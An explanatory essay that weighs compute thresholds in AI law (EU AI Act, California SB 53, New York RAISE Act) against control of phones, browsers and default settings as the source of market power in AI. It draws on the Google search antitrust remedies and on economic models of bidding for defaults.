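# Is AI governance built on compute aimed at the wrong source of market power?

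## The question and the terms it needs

Governments that regulate the most advanced AI systems often do it through compute, which here means both the computing power used to train and run AI models and the chips that supply it. The usual tool is a compute threshold, an amount of training compute (such as 10²⁶ arithmetic operations) above which a law places extra duties on a model's developer. Critics argue that lasting power in AI markets will come instead from the phones, browsers and apps through which people reach AI systems, and from the settings that determine which system they reach first.

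Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is one of two companies that illustrate the dispute. It builds very large models but makes no phone or operating system. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus the company filed before selling shares to the public, Mowshowitz (2026) put its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the customers whose payments must cover that sum can leave at any time.

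Apple is close to the reverse case. Apple (2026) counted more than 2.5 billion active devices in January. Many customers own several, so it has fewer users than devices, though almost certainly more than a billion. That same month Apple agreed to build its next generation of models on Google's Gemini, according to a joint statement published by Google (2026). Apple released the rebuilt version of Siri, its assistant, in September with iOS 27, the iPhone software described in AppleInsider's *iOS 27 is available to download to your iPhone right now* (2026). MacRumors' *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (2026) reports on code suggesting that Apple also designed Siri to work with other firms' models, including Claude. Such code is much stronger evidence of what Apple could do than of what it plans to do.

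The company that can more easily replace the other has more power. If only one or two laboratories can train a model good enough for Siri, Apple has to buy from them and they can set the price. If six can, Apple can make them compete, and a laboratory that wants to be on Apple's devices has to accept the terms it is offered. A laboratory, in turn, can do without Apple as long as people will make the effort to install its app or visit its website.

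### From chips to users

An AI assistant on a phone depends on a long production chain whose early stages are physical. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* divides chipmaking into design, fabrication, and assembly, testing and packaging. Nvidia designs most of the graphics processors used for AI, which do many calculations at once, but manufactures none of them. The OECD report puts Nvidia's share above 80%, while *Unpacking the AI supply chain*, by the Bank for International Settlements economists Gambacorta and Shreeti, puts it above 90%. Part of Nvidia's market power comes from CUDA, the software that programmers learned to use with its chips and would have to give up if they switched to another company's chips.

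Fabrication is even more concentrated. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC said in 2024 that its technology went into 99% of the world's AI chips. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only one to have commercialised the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

Finished chips go into data centres, where most developers rent them from cloud providers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold nearly three-quarters of the global cloud market, according to Gambacorta and Shreeti. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) puts three companies' share of capacity at roughly two-thirds. Developers use the rented chips and a great deal of data to build a model once, which is called training, and then use chips to run it each time someone uses it, which is called inference. Training takes a large amount of compute, regardless of how many customers the model later attracts.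 Inference compute grows with every new user, so a laboratory that wins customers needs more chips.

The next link is the model itself. Gambacorta and Shreeti count over 300 large general-purpose models and call this layer more open to challenge than chips or cloud, but add that only a handful of firms make them. Despite the number of models, revenue is concentrated. Ramzanali and Thayer, who filed a brief in the US litigation over Google's search monopoly, cite an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together received 88% of what other companies paid in 2025 to call models from their own software. Applications such as ChatGPT are built on top of the models.

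Gambacorta and Shreeti's map ends at applications, which leaves out two further links, the device and the user. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (Scott Morton, 2026) starts with those links. To be useful on a phone, an assistant needs a way for the user to call it up, some view of what the user is doing, the ability to act inside other apps, and access to the phone's own processor. All of these depend on the operating system, and Apple and Google supply almost every mobile operating system in Europe. A popular app can play a similar role to a phone. *Innovation or Infringement* (2026) describes how Meta began adding its assistant to WhatsApp for European consumers in March 2025, with a blue circle icon and a place in the search function.

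Some firms own many parts of the AI supply chain, so laboratories and device owners cannot be neatly separated. Google designs AI chips, rents out data centres, trains Gemini, and controls both Android and the most visited website. It is also among Anthropic's largest investors and compute suppliers. Ramzanali and Thayer conclude that Google gains whether it or Anthropic wins.

A link is a bottleneck when rivals need it to compete and one or a few firms control it. A large market share alone does not make a link a bottleneck. ChatGPT had about 60% of the chatbot market in 2024, according to Gambacorta and Shreeti, but a rival chatbot can run without anything from ChatGPT. Nvidia comes closer, although Google can run Gemini on chips it designed itself. ASML is about as clear a case as there is, since nobody can make the newest chips without its machines. Whether the phone is a bottleneck is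 contested. A rival assistant can reach people through an ordinary app or a website, but there is disagreement about how much it loses by having to do so.

How long a shortage lasts also matters. If a chip shortage ends when new factories open, the chips' owners will have had a few very profitable years but little lasting market power.

### Safety and market power

Safety regulators want to know who could build a system capable of serious harm, preferably before anyone does, while competition authorities want to know who can exclude rivals and set the terms for everyone else. The two concerns are often raised together, but they can involve different parts of the AI supply chain.

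ASML is a good place to intervene if the aim is safety. A single company makes a large machine that governments can count and whose sale they can block. As a place to protect competition among assistants it is much less promising, because ASML does not sell one and has little reason to care which one people use. (Not quite none: the OECD notes that it has bought a stake in Mistral, a French model developer.)

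The home button on an Android phone is the opposite case. Scott Morton reports that a long press on it opens Google's own tools. Whoever decides what that press does may decide which assistant many people use. Controlling it would give a safety regulator almost nothing, because a developer can train a dangerous model without having any users. The developer can also release an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, without needing a phone maker's permission.

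The criticism that compute is the wrong target is therefore mainly about competition. A compute threshold that lawmakers set only to learn who is training the largest models has not failed if market shares do not change. The criticism applies to the more ambitious claim that whoever governs compute also governs economic power in AI.

Some advocates of compute governance go part of the way towards that claim. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, is mostly about safety and enforcement, but it also discusses directing compute to academics and start-ups that lack it, which is a kind of competition policy. It warns, too, that intrusive controls on compute could prop up firms that are already powerful, and that companies might capture the regulator. Writers whose main worry is market power disagree about where to look for it. The Brookings commentary,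 like the critics of compute rules, treats market bottlenecks as a separate question from AI risk, but its list of chokepoints leaves out phones and consists of data, compute and models.

### The vocabulary of competition

Market power is the ability to raise prices, lower quality or exclude rivals without losing much business. The only pharmacy open on a Sunday has a little of it. The US Justice Department wrote in 2008 that a small degree of market power is very common and does not warrant intervention. American law is concerned only with monopoly power, which is a much larger degree of market power. With free AI assistants, the harm may never appear in the price, so the signs to look for would be more advertising, weaker privacy or slower improvement.

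A default is the product that people use unless they change a setting. The Siri app on iOS 27 opens with Siri, but users can quickly switch to ChatGPT (Mendes, 2026, *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*). Whether this default gives Apple any power depends on how many users switch and why the others stay.

Foreclosure means shutting rivals out of customers or inputs they need to compete. Suppose a bakery pays every café in town to stock only its bread. A newcomer may bake a better loaf and still fail, because the cafés were the only way to reach people at breakfast. Foreclosure can also be partial. Scott Morton accepts that a determined Android user can install a rival assistant as an ordinary app, but objects that the app then cannot do most of what makes an assistant useful.

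Single-homing means using one provider of a service, and multi-homing means using several side by side. Most people carry one phone, so they single-home on phones, but they may keep two taxi apps on it and open whichever is cheaper. Scott Morton's argument depends on this combination. Even if people would use three AI assistants, all three have to reach them through one device, and the owner of its operating system decides how well each assistant works.

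In the United States, the government or a private plaintiff can bring a monopolisation case under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the country's main law against monopolies. The plaintiff begins by defining a market, which usually means working out which products customers would accept as substitutes. Much of the case depends on this definition. Ramzanali and Thayer repeat an example from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal competition agencies, in which the only supermarket in town is still the only supermarket after it starts selling pet food and competing with a pet shop. The plaintiff then has to show that the defendant holds monopoly power in that market. Holding monopoly power is legal in itself, so the plaintiff must also prove anticompetitive conduct, as the Justice Department's *Competition and Monopoly* explains. A firm that became dominant by making a better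 product has not broken the law. (The department withdrew that report in 2009, but this requirement comes from the Supreme Court.) The FTC's examples of anticompetitive conduct include exclusive contracts, tying the sale of one product to another, pricing below cost and refusing to deal, but it counts such acts only where they lack a business justification. If the plaintiff proves all this, the judge orders a remedy meant to restore competition, which can range from a ban on one type of contract to a break-up. Mehta (2025), in *United States v. Google LLC*, is a remedy ruling on Google's payments for default placement in search.

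Scott Morton says such cases can take a decade to produce a remedy, so she prefers the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA). It designates certain large platforms as gatekeepers and imposes duties on them in advance, without a trial over each market. One duty is interoperability, which requires a gatekeeper to let rivals' products use the same device functions as its own products.

### Three positions

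One position is that compute is the right place to govern AI, because chips are physical objects that regulators can count and withhold, and very few companies make them. Heim and colleagues argue for this, mainly on safety grounds. A second position is that distribution matters more, because whoever controls the phone, the browser and the default settings will control the market, as happened in search. Scott Morton and Ramzanali and Thayer hold versions of this view. A third is that neither compute nor distribution is a lasting bottleneck, since new firms keep arriving and users move when something better appears. Much of this position's argument about distribution comes from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE). In a white paper, ICLE agrees that competition in AI increasingly depends on how assistants reach their users, but takes the rapid pace of model releases as a sign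 of intense rivalry.

Evidence could settle several of these claims, including whether compute will stay scarce. Heim and colleagues concede that the compute needed to reach any given level of capability keeps falling, and expect only the most capable models to remain limited to a few developers, as long as extra compute keeps improving capability.

Another question is why people stay with defaults. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Urges DC Circuit to Affirm Google's Liability but Strengthen Remedy* (2026) stresses the trial court's finding that Google's payments foreclosed a substantial share of the search market. ICLE (2026) replies that users choose Google even where its rivals are just as easy to reach. Market shares alone can't show whether users stay out of inertia or preference. Finding out requires changing the default and observing what people do.

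It is also unclear how far a company can get without its own device. ChatGPT had reached a billion monthly users by August 2026, though OpenAI had no phone or widely used browser. Five days after OpenAI announced that figure, Google announced the same one for Gemini, which it had spread through products people already used. Ramzanali and Thayer think these channels explain much of how Google caught up. The figures could also reflect improvements in Gemini itself, and the model Google released in November 2025 was strong enough to alarm OpenAI's management.

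The last factual dispute is over remedies. Mehta let Google keep paying for default placement as long as the deals are not exclusive, partly because he expected AI companies to put pressure on its search business. Economic Liberties' *Gemini's Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened* calls that expectation mistaken, and the American Antitrust Institute wants the appeals court to ban the payments altogether. Both groups, like ICLE and Ramzanali and Thayer, were writing to persuade that court. If a payment ban moved few users, the distribution argument might still be right about where power comes from, but it would be much less useful to regulators.

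## The case for governing AI through compute

The fullest statement of the case for compute is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024). Its nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and a number of universities, and they disagree among themselves about which policies would be wise. They agree that the capabilities of the most advanced AI depend heavily on compute, and that governments can control compute more easily than anything else a developer needs. (The shorter piece by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues makes the same case.)

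Their evidence for the first claim is how much developers have been willing to spend. The compute behind notable AI systems doubled about every six months after 2010 and grew 350-million-fold in 13 years. Better chips explain only part of this, since the computation a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. Companies made up the difference by buying more chips, because the returns were fairly predictable. Researchers have found that a model's prediction errors shrink steadily as its developer adds compute and data, a pattern described by what are called scaling laws. Particular skills are harder to forecast and sometimes appear suddenly.

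The second claim rests on a comparison of compute with the other inputs a developer needs, which are data, algorithms and talented people. Sastry and colleagues rate all four inputs on four properties. Compute rates high on every property, and no other input rates high on any. The ratings are their own judgements, so the reasons behind them matter more than the ratings themselves.

### Why compute rather than data, algorithms or talent

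The first property is detectability. Amazon announced a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips that would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, storage and networking. Such a cluster needs a large building, permits and a power connection. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only around 140 data centres of the largest class existed in 2023. A dataset or an algorithm leaves no comparable trace, because someone can store it on ordinary equipment.

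A regulator that finds a data centre still needs records from its operator, because most large data centres do ordinary computing and a satellite image doesn't show which model is running inside. Spreading a training run across several sites may make it harder to detect.

Excludability is the ability to keep someone from using a thing. Anyone who wants to compute on an AI chip has to own it or rent it, and whoever holds the chip can disconnect a renter. A chip in use by one customer is also unavailable to others. Anyone can copy an algorithm once it is published, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Companies can keep data and algorithms secret for a while, which is why both rate medium rather than low for excludability, but the protection comes from copyright, contracts and criminal law, which work poorly across borders. The limits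 on controlling access to talent are mostly moral. A government can refuse a researcher a visa, but privacy and freedom of association rightly stop it from going much further.

Chips are also easy to measure. A regulator can count them, and each type has a known speed, memory capacity and connection bandwidth. Talent has no comparable unit. Citation counts vary by field and favour older researchers, and they would be a poor guide to who can get a large training run to work. Data falls in between, because its volume is easy to measure but its quality is not.

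The last property is a concentrated supply chain. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares it with nuclear technology. Each of the goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in AI chip production have one to three. New suppliers can't appear quickly, since the machines that print the finest circuits took decades to develop. Data has no comparable supply chain. Concentration leaves a safety regulator with fewer companies to deal with. Whether it also gives those companies lasting market power is a separate question.

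With most products, governments regulate harmful uses or hold the manufacturer liable afterwards. Sastry and colleagues expect rules on the use of AI as well, but give two reasons why these would be too weak without oversight of training. First, a single copy of a trained model needs little compute to run, so nobody could find every copy, particularly after a theft or an open-weight release. Second, the damage may not depend much on how widely the model is used. A pathogen that one person designs with a model's help is dangerous wherever the design spreads, and a model that its developer uses only internally could still cause harm. Training is easier to oversee because the project is large enough to detect.

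### Knowing, steering and enforcing

The paper describes three uses for control over compute. The one closest to current law is visibility, which means knowing who is building what. Governments can require developers to report large training runs, and require cloud providers to check who their large customers are, much as banks do. Cloud providers already track each customer's chip-hours for billing. A more ambitious scheme would register every advanced chip at the factory and record each later transfer. The most intrusive would monitor the computations themselves, which the paper says could be disastrous for privacy unless the method hid the content of the work. The paper also raises the concern that the regulator's own files would be an attractive target for spies.

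Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison argued in 2023 that AI would be much harder to verify than nuclear weapons, because weapons are physical and countable while AI is digital. Governing AI through compute partly avoids this problem, because the chips that train AI models are physical and countable. But an inspector who has counted the chips still doesn't know what they computed.

Allocation, the second use, means steering resources towards some developers or projects and away from others. The United States and Britain are paying for national computing resources for researchers who cannot afford commercial prices. The United States has also restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Sastry and colleagues also consider two other proposals, though they are not sure either is a good idea. The first is a "compute reserve", which would buy most of the leading chips at market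 prices and release them at a pace the government thought safe. The second is an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European particle physics centre.

Such steering could help or harm competition. A government computing centre for academics and start-ups gives them an alternative to the big cloud companies. Giving them credits to spend with those companies is quicker to arrange but can reinforce the companies' position.

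The third use is enforcement. A cloud provider can cut off a customer who breaks the rules, and Belfield would make the right to accumulate large numbers of chips conditional on accepting oversight. Sastry and colleagues also describe chips that would not connect into large clusters, chips that would stop working without a renewed digital licence, and training runs that could start only after several parties had signed, as with the locks on some nuclear weapons. They call these ideas highly speculative, and a remote off-switch would itself be a security hazard.

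### How a threshold works

Most of the law so far uses only the first of these, through compute thresholds. A threshold applies to the total number of operations in a training run, not to the speed of the chips, which is measured in operations per second. The total is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each, the share of that speed the run achieves (its utilisation), and the length of the run in seconds. Utilisation is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

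Take 32,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, at 40% utilisation for 90 days:

32,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 10²⁶ operations

At 30% utilisation the same cluster would need about 120 days. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, an older chip, performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. At that rate it would take about 10,000 years to reach 10²⁶.

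The run in the example uses 69 million chip-hours. It would cost about $125 million at the rental price Heim and Koessler assume, $1.80 per hour, which they call optimistic, and nearly $390 million at the $5.60 that Sastry and colleagues use. Sastry and colleagues put the cost of a run of 10²⁶ operations at no less than $100 million, and their worked figures, for a run a fifth that size at 30% utilisation, imply about $520 million. Prices have changed since 2024, but on any of these figures a university laboratory is far below the threshold.

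A developer can calculate a training run's compute before the run starts, because it has to plan the run and reserve the chips. The cloud provider can check that figure against the bill without seeing the model or the data. Regulators don't yet make much use of this option. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on figures that developers report themselves, and that none had set up an independent technical check.

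There is some disagreement about which training compute to count. Developers first train a model on a very large body of data, called pre-training, and then improve it with further training. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, since in 2024 the later stages usually added about 1% to the total and developers repeat them many times. The EU and California count both. That choice looks better now than it did in 2024 because reinforcement learning, a kind of training done after pre-training, has become relatively more important, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out.

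### The thresholds in law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training a model. Companies had to notify the federal government when they planned to train a model above it, report how they protected the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), and share the results of tests in which experts tried to make it behave dangerously. No publicly known model had reached this threshold when the order came out. For models trained mainly on biological sequences the threshold was 10²³, because specialised models need much less compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was trained with less than that.

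A separate duty covered computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, whatever their owners used them for. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in under twelve days. The 32,000-chip cluster in the example has about a third of that capacity, so it would not have triggered the duty for clusters, although its run would have triggered the duties for models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

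The EU's threshold is lower and triggers more duties. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and a model with such capabilities counts as posing systemic risk. According to Heim and Koessler, its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Providers must also meet the requirements for all general-purpose models, such as documentation and a copyright policy. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the duty to notify begins as soon as a provider expects to exceed the threshold, which can be while it is still planning the training run.

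A provider whose model is above the compute threshold can try to rebut the presumption that it poses systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, including its number of users. Andrš (2026) writes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may also cover models that a company never releases to the public.

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

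California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, also uses the 10²⁶ threshold. According to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), anyone who has trained a model above the threshold, or has started to, must publish a short report when releasing each new model, covering basic matters such as the model's intended uses and the restrictions on it. The developer must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

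The heavier duties fall on developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue. They must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk and follow it, summarise their risk assessments for each new model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

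New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, then signed an amended version in March 2026 that brought it much closer to California's law. The original covered models that both used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, while the final version uses California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that the test for a large developer, which used to depend on compute, is now California's $500 million revenue threshold. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

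New York's law remains stricter in places. Developers have 72 hours to disclose an incident, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules. It is uncertain how long either state's law will survive. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 order in which President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

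All these laws base their thresholds on training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing threshold regimes and found none that imposes a duty tied to inference, although inference uses most of the world's AI compute. A training threshold therefore leaves out the compute that best indicates a company's market position.

### A cheap first filter

Defenders of thresholds would not be troubled by that last point, because they aren't trying to measure market position. Heim and Koessler call training compute a "crude proxy" even for risk. More compute usually reduces a model's errors, fewer errors usually make it more capable, and more capable models are usually more dangerous, but each of these relationships is loose. They therefore want thresholds to serve only as an initial filter that picks out the few models that deserve a closer look, and test results to determine which safety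 measures those models need. Environmental regulators similarly check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before they pay for a full assessment.

Heim and Koessler accept that testing every model's capabilities directly would track risk better than using compute as a proxy, but testing is expensive, experts disagree about which tests are adequate, and a developer could choose tests that favor its model. Testing also has to wait until there is a model to test, whereas a rule about securing a model against theft has to apply during training. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion and gives thresholds for compute, capability and risk separate functions, so none can replace the others.

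Heim and Koessler also think most AI regulation should have nothing to do with compute. Whether a hiring tool discriminates depends on how an employer uses it, and a small model can infringe copyright as easily as a large one. They suggest combining training compute with user numbers to identify the most widely used models, but user numbers aren't available before release.

Compute thresholds filter for risk, but they have come to look like a policy on market power because they catch many of the companies that worry competition authorities. Belfield observes that regulating the largest training runs means regulating the biggest technology companies and the laboratories that depend on their compute. However, the thresholds select companies by the size of their training runs, and the duties that follow concern safety tests, incidents and security. A developer could comply with all of SB 53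 and still pay phone makers to exclude its rivals. California's legislature found that greater transparency can advance competition, but it included no duty aimed at competition itself.

Sastry and colleagues propose limiting compute controls to industrial-scale computing so that the controls don't entrench powerful firms. Critics of a stricter proposal, to require licences for large amounts of compute, expect it to create barriers to entry. This objection is weaker against the present thresholds, because they mostly require reports and tests, and a threshold of 10²⁶ operations applies to developers that have already spent a great deal.

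### When the number ages

The EU's fixed threshold of 10²⁵ operations already looks out of date. In 2024, according to Heim and Koessler, the most advanced models had used between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold was at the bottom of that range. Training compute was then growing about fourfold a year, a rate at which a threshold set at the frontier falls to a tenth of it in 20 months. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ in the following months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update.

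In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and giving developers a way to rebut the presumption. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ and review it periodically.

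Raising the threshold isn't obviously right, however. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability, so a regulator worried about a particular capability, such as help with building weapons, would have to lower the threshold over time. That would gradually bring in start-ups and academics who pose little risk in other respects. A regulator who wants to watch the most advanced models has to raise the threshold. Heim and Koessler read the AI Act as having the second aim, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Cheaper chips also let more companies cross the threshold without making a model at that threshold any more dangerous.

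The simplest way to keep a compute threshold current is to write a number into the law and let someone change it. The Commission can amend the EU's threshold by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, without reopening the AI Act. Executive Order 14110 gave the job of updating its threshold to the Secretary of Commerce. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, but it can only make recommendations to the legislature. The European experience suggests that the power to update does little without a deadline for using it.

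Heim and Koessler also describe a threshold that updates automatically, for example by tracking the largest training run to date or a tenth of it. That would remove the delay, but a competitor's run might then change a developer's legal position. It also fits badly with California's instructions to its reviewers, who must favour definitions that a developer can apply before it starts training. A third possibility is to adjust the compute count for better algorithms, a measure known as effective compute. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against this for now because researchers have not agreed on how to measure it.

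The direction of change matters less if the threshold is only a filter. Setting it too low would then make some companies do an evaluation they didn't need, though a provider in the EU can ask for an exemption. Setting it too high is worse, because nobody looks at the models it misses.

Updating thresholds cannot stop a given capability from becoming cheaper to develop, and Sastry and colleagues accept that compute will eventually stop being a way to control it. The lead of the few largest developers would at least give governments time to prepare defences before the same abilities spread. Belfield writes that his proposals would be much less compelling if scaling stopped working or algorithms improved sharply. Developers are also already getting better answers from finished models, increasingly, by using more compute each time a model runs, and a threshold that counts only training compute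 does not include that extra compute.

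## The case that control of users and defaults matters more

A compute threshold identifies the companies that train the largest models, while people who think distribution matters more focus on the companies that already have the users. Scott Morton, an economist at Yale and at Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, made this argument about AI assistants in July 2026. Others made it in August to the appeals court in Washington that is reviewing the Google search case. Google and the Justice Department have asked that court to hear the case as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

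These writers agree more on the mechanism than on the remedy. Economic Liberties wants a sale of Chrome on top of the payment ban that the American Antitrust Institute is seeking, and Ramzanali and Thayer would break Google into smaller companies. Cooper, Fletcher, Gaynor and colleagues (2026), a group of eight that includes Scott Morton, could accept a ban, but in *Brief of Economists and Legal & Technology Scholars as Amici Curiae* they suggest letting Google pay for the default on at most half of a phone maker's devices. Scott Morton isn't a neutral party, because she had consulted for Microsoft, which owns the rival search engine Bing, and was an expert for advertisers seeking damages from Google, as disclosed in Scott Morton and Heidhues (2025).

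### How one default pays for the next

The theory is that defaults reinforce themselves. A default brings a search engine users who would not have chosen it, and those users bring data and advertising revenue. The data improve the product, and the revenue pays for the next default. Scott Morton and David Dinielli called defaults barriers to entry in a paper published by the Omidyar Network (2020). By July 2026, American enforcers were telling the appeals court about a data-fuelled "flywheel", according to May (2026) in *Google's search monopoly rents still flowing, US DOJ, states tell appeals court*.

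People may keep a default because they don't know they have a choice, don't want to make the effort, or take the default for a recommendation, according to a ProMarket article on the search trial. Defaults can have a large effect. *The Counterintuitive Economics of Default Positions* (Chen and Schwartz, 2025) cites a comparison from the American case against Microsoft in the 1990s, in which Internet Explorer's share grew from 20% to 90% at internet providers that made it the default browser, and from 20% to 30% at the others. The comparison probably overstates the effect of defaults today, because changing browsers then meant a slow download.

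More users make a search engine better, because it can learn from what people click after typing a query. Hovenkamp (2024), in *The Competitive Effects of Search Engine Defaults*, built a model of how this learning interacts with a default. Two search engines compete, and each user weighs their quality, how annoying their ads are, and a personal taste for one or the other. Using the engine that isn't the default also carries a switching cost. If neither company changes its advertising, the default adds this much to its holder's market share:

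σ / 2(t − η)

Here σ is the cost of switching, t is the strength of users' personal tastes, and η is how much an engine improves as its share of users grows. With the made-up values σ = 0.1 and t = 1, the default adds 5 percentage points of market share if there is no learning (η = 0) and 25 if learning is strong (η = 0.8). In the second case, the first 5 points make the default engine better and its rival worse, which moves another 4 points of users, then 3.2, and so on until the total reaches 25. A default can therefore matter a lot even when switching is easy, which is Hovenkamp's answer to the claim that competition is one click away.

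The result in this example depends on η. Hovenkamp notes that most research finds diminishing returns to learning, so each extra user improves a large search engine less than a small one. This strengthens the case for opening up the market, because a regulator who moved some users from the leader to a small rival would improve the rival more than it hurt the leader. But diminishing returns also weaken the loop. A leader that has already learned most of what it can from its users stops pulling ahead on quality, and a rival may need enough users to compete, but not as many as the leader has.

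### Bidding for a default

In the last part of the loop, the company with more revenue can pay more for the next default. Suppose, with invented figures, that two search engines are bidding to be the default on a new phone. The incumbent earns $50 from each user and its rival earns $20. Half of the phone's buyers will keep whatever default they find, and the other half will choose for themselves. Winning the default is therefore worth $25 per phone to the incumbent and $10 to the rival. The incumbent wins by paying slightly more than $10 per phone, and keeps almost $15.

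The share of buyers who keep the default affects the price of being the default search engine, but not which engine wins the bidding. Chen and Schwartz explain that if everyone uses one of two engines, the default moves the same people whoever holds it, so the engine that earns more from each person can pay more. An engine can earn more because it is better or because it shows more ads.

| Change to the example | Incumbent's highest bid | Rival's highest bid | Winner |
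| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $25.00 | $10.00 | Incumbent |
| Only one buyer in ten keeps the default | $5.00 | $2.00 | Incumbent |
| The rival earns $60 per user | $25.00 | $30.00 | Rival |
| The rival earns $20 now and expects each new user to be worth another $35 later | $25.00 | $27.50 | Rival |
| The rival expects that $35, and losing would also cost the incumbent $4 per phone from users it keeps | $29.00 | $27.50 | Incumbent |

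The $35 could come from learning. A small search engine improves a lot with more users and can earn more from them later, so it may be willing to bid for a default at a loss today, and an investor might fund that bid.

The incumbent also considers future losses, however, which explains the $4 in the last row. Suppose 40 of every 100 buyers would choose the incumbent whatever the default was. If a stronger rival forces the incumbent to show fewer ads, and its earnings from each of those 40 people fall from $50 to $40, it loses $400 per 100 phones, or $4 per phone, and it will pay to avoid that loss. Cooper and colleagues base this part of their argument on a 1982 article by the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery about why a monopolist would pay more for a new patent than a newcomer would. The monopolist is protecting a monopoly profit, while the newcomer can win only the smaller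 profit available in a competitive market.

Cooper and colleagues predict that Google will win every default for as long as it can pay for them. Judge Mehta conceded in his remedy ruling that phone makers would have good reason to stay with Google because it could pay more. But the prediction is a little too strong. Chen and Schwartz show that when two firms bid for a default, the winner is the one whose victory gives them the larger combined profit. That is usually the firm with the better product. But if most users can switch easily, the stronger firm would have to limit its ads to keep them, so the weaker firm may outbid it. Chen and Schwartz add that the rule need not hold with three or more bidders, which is important for AI assistants because there are at least five serious contenders.

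The phone maker may also care about more than the payment. In the example, it would take the rival's $10 over the incumbent's $25 if it expected the rival's product to add more than $15 of profit per phone. Apple says it chooses the search engine that is best for iPhone buyers.

Phone makers would earn more if the search engines were more evenly matched. If the rival earned $45 per user, it could bid $22.50, and the incumbent would have to pay slightly more than that instead of slightly more than $10. Scott Morton and Heidhues therefore call Google's payments relatively low, although they amount to billions of dollars, and expect phone makers to earn more once rivals can compete for their users. They also expect some of the money to reach phone buyers through lower prices, but Hovenkamp thinks search defaults are unlikely to make phones cheaper. No single phone maker has much reason to create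 a competitor to Google, because it would lose income by accepting a lower bid while every other phone maker shared in the benefit.

### Which parts carry over to assistants

The argument was developed for search, and some parts of it fit AI assistants better than others.

Defaults may matter more for assistants than for search engines. A search engine that isn't the default works just as well once someone opens it, but an assistant that isn't the default may be unable to read the screen or act in other apps. Scott Morton writes that on Android, Google currently reserves those functions for its own services. Someone who switches then gets a worse product, even if the underlying model is better. This matters less for people who want help with an essay or code, because they can type into an ordinary app. ChatGPT reached a billion monthly users without a phone of its own.

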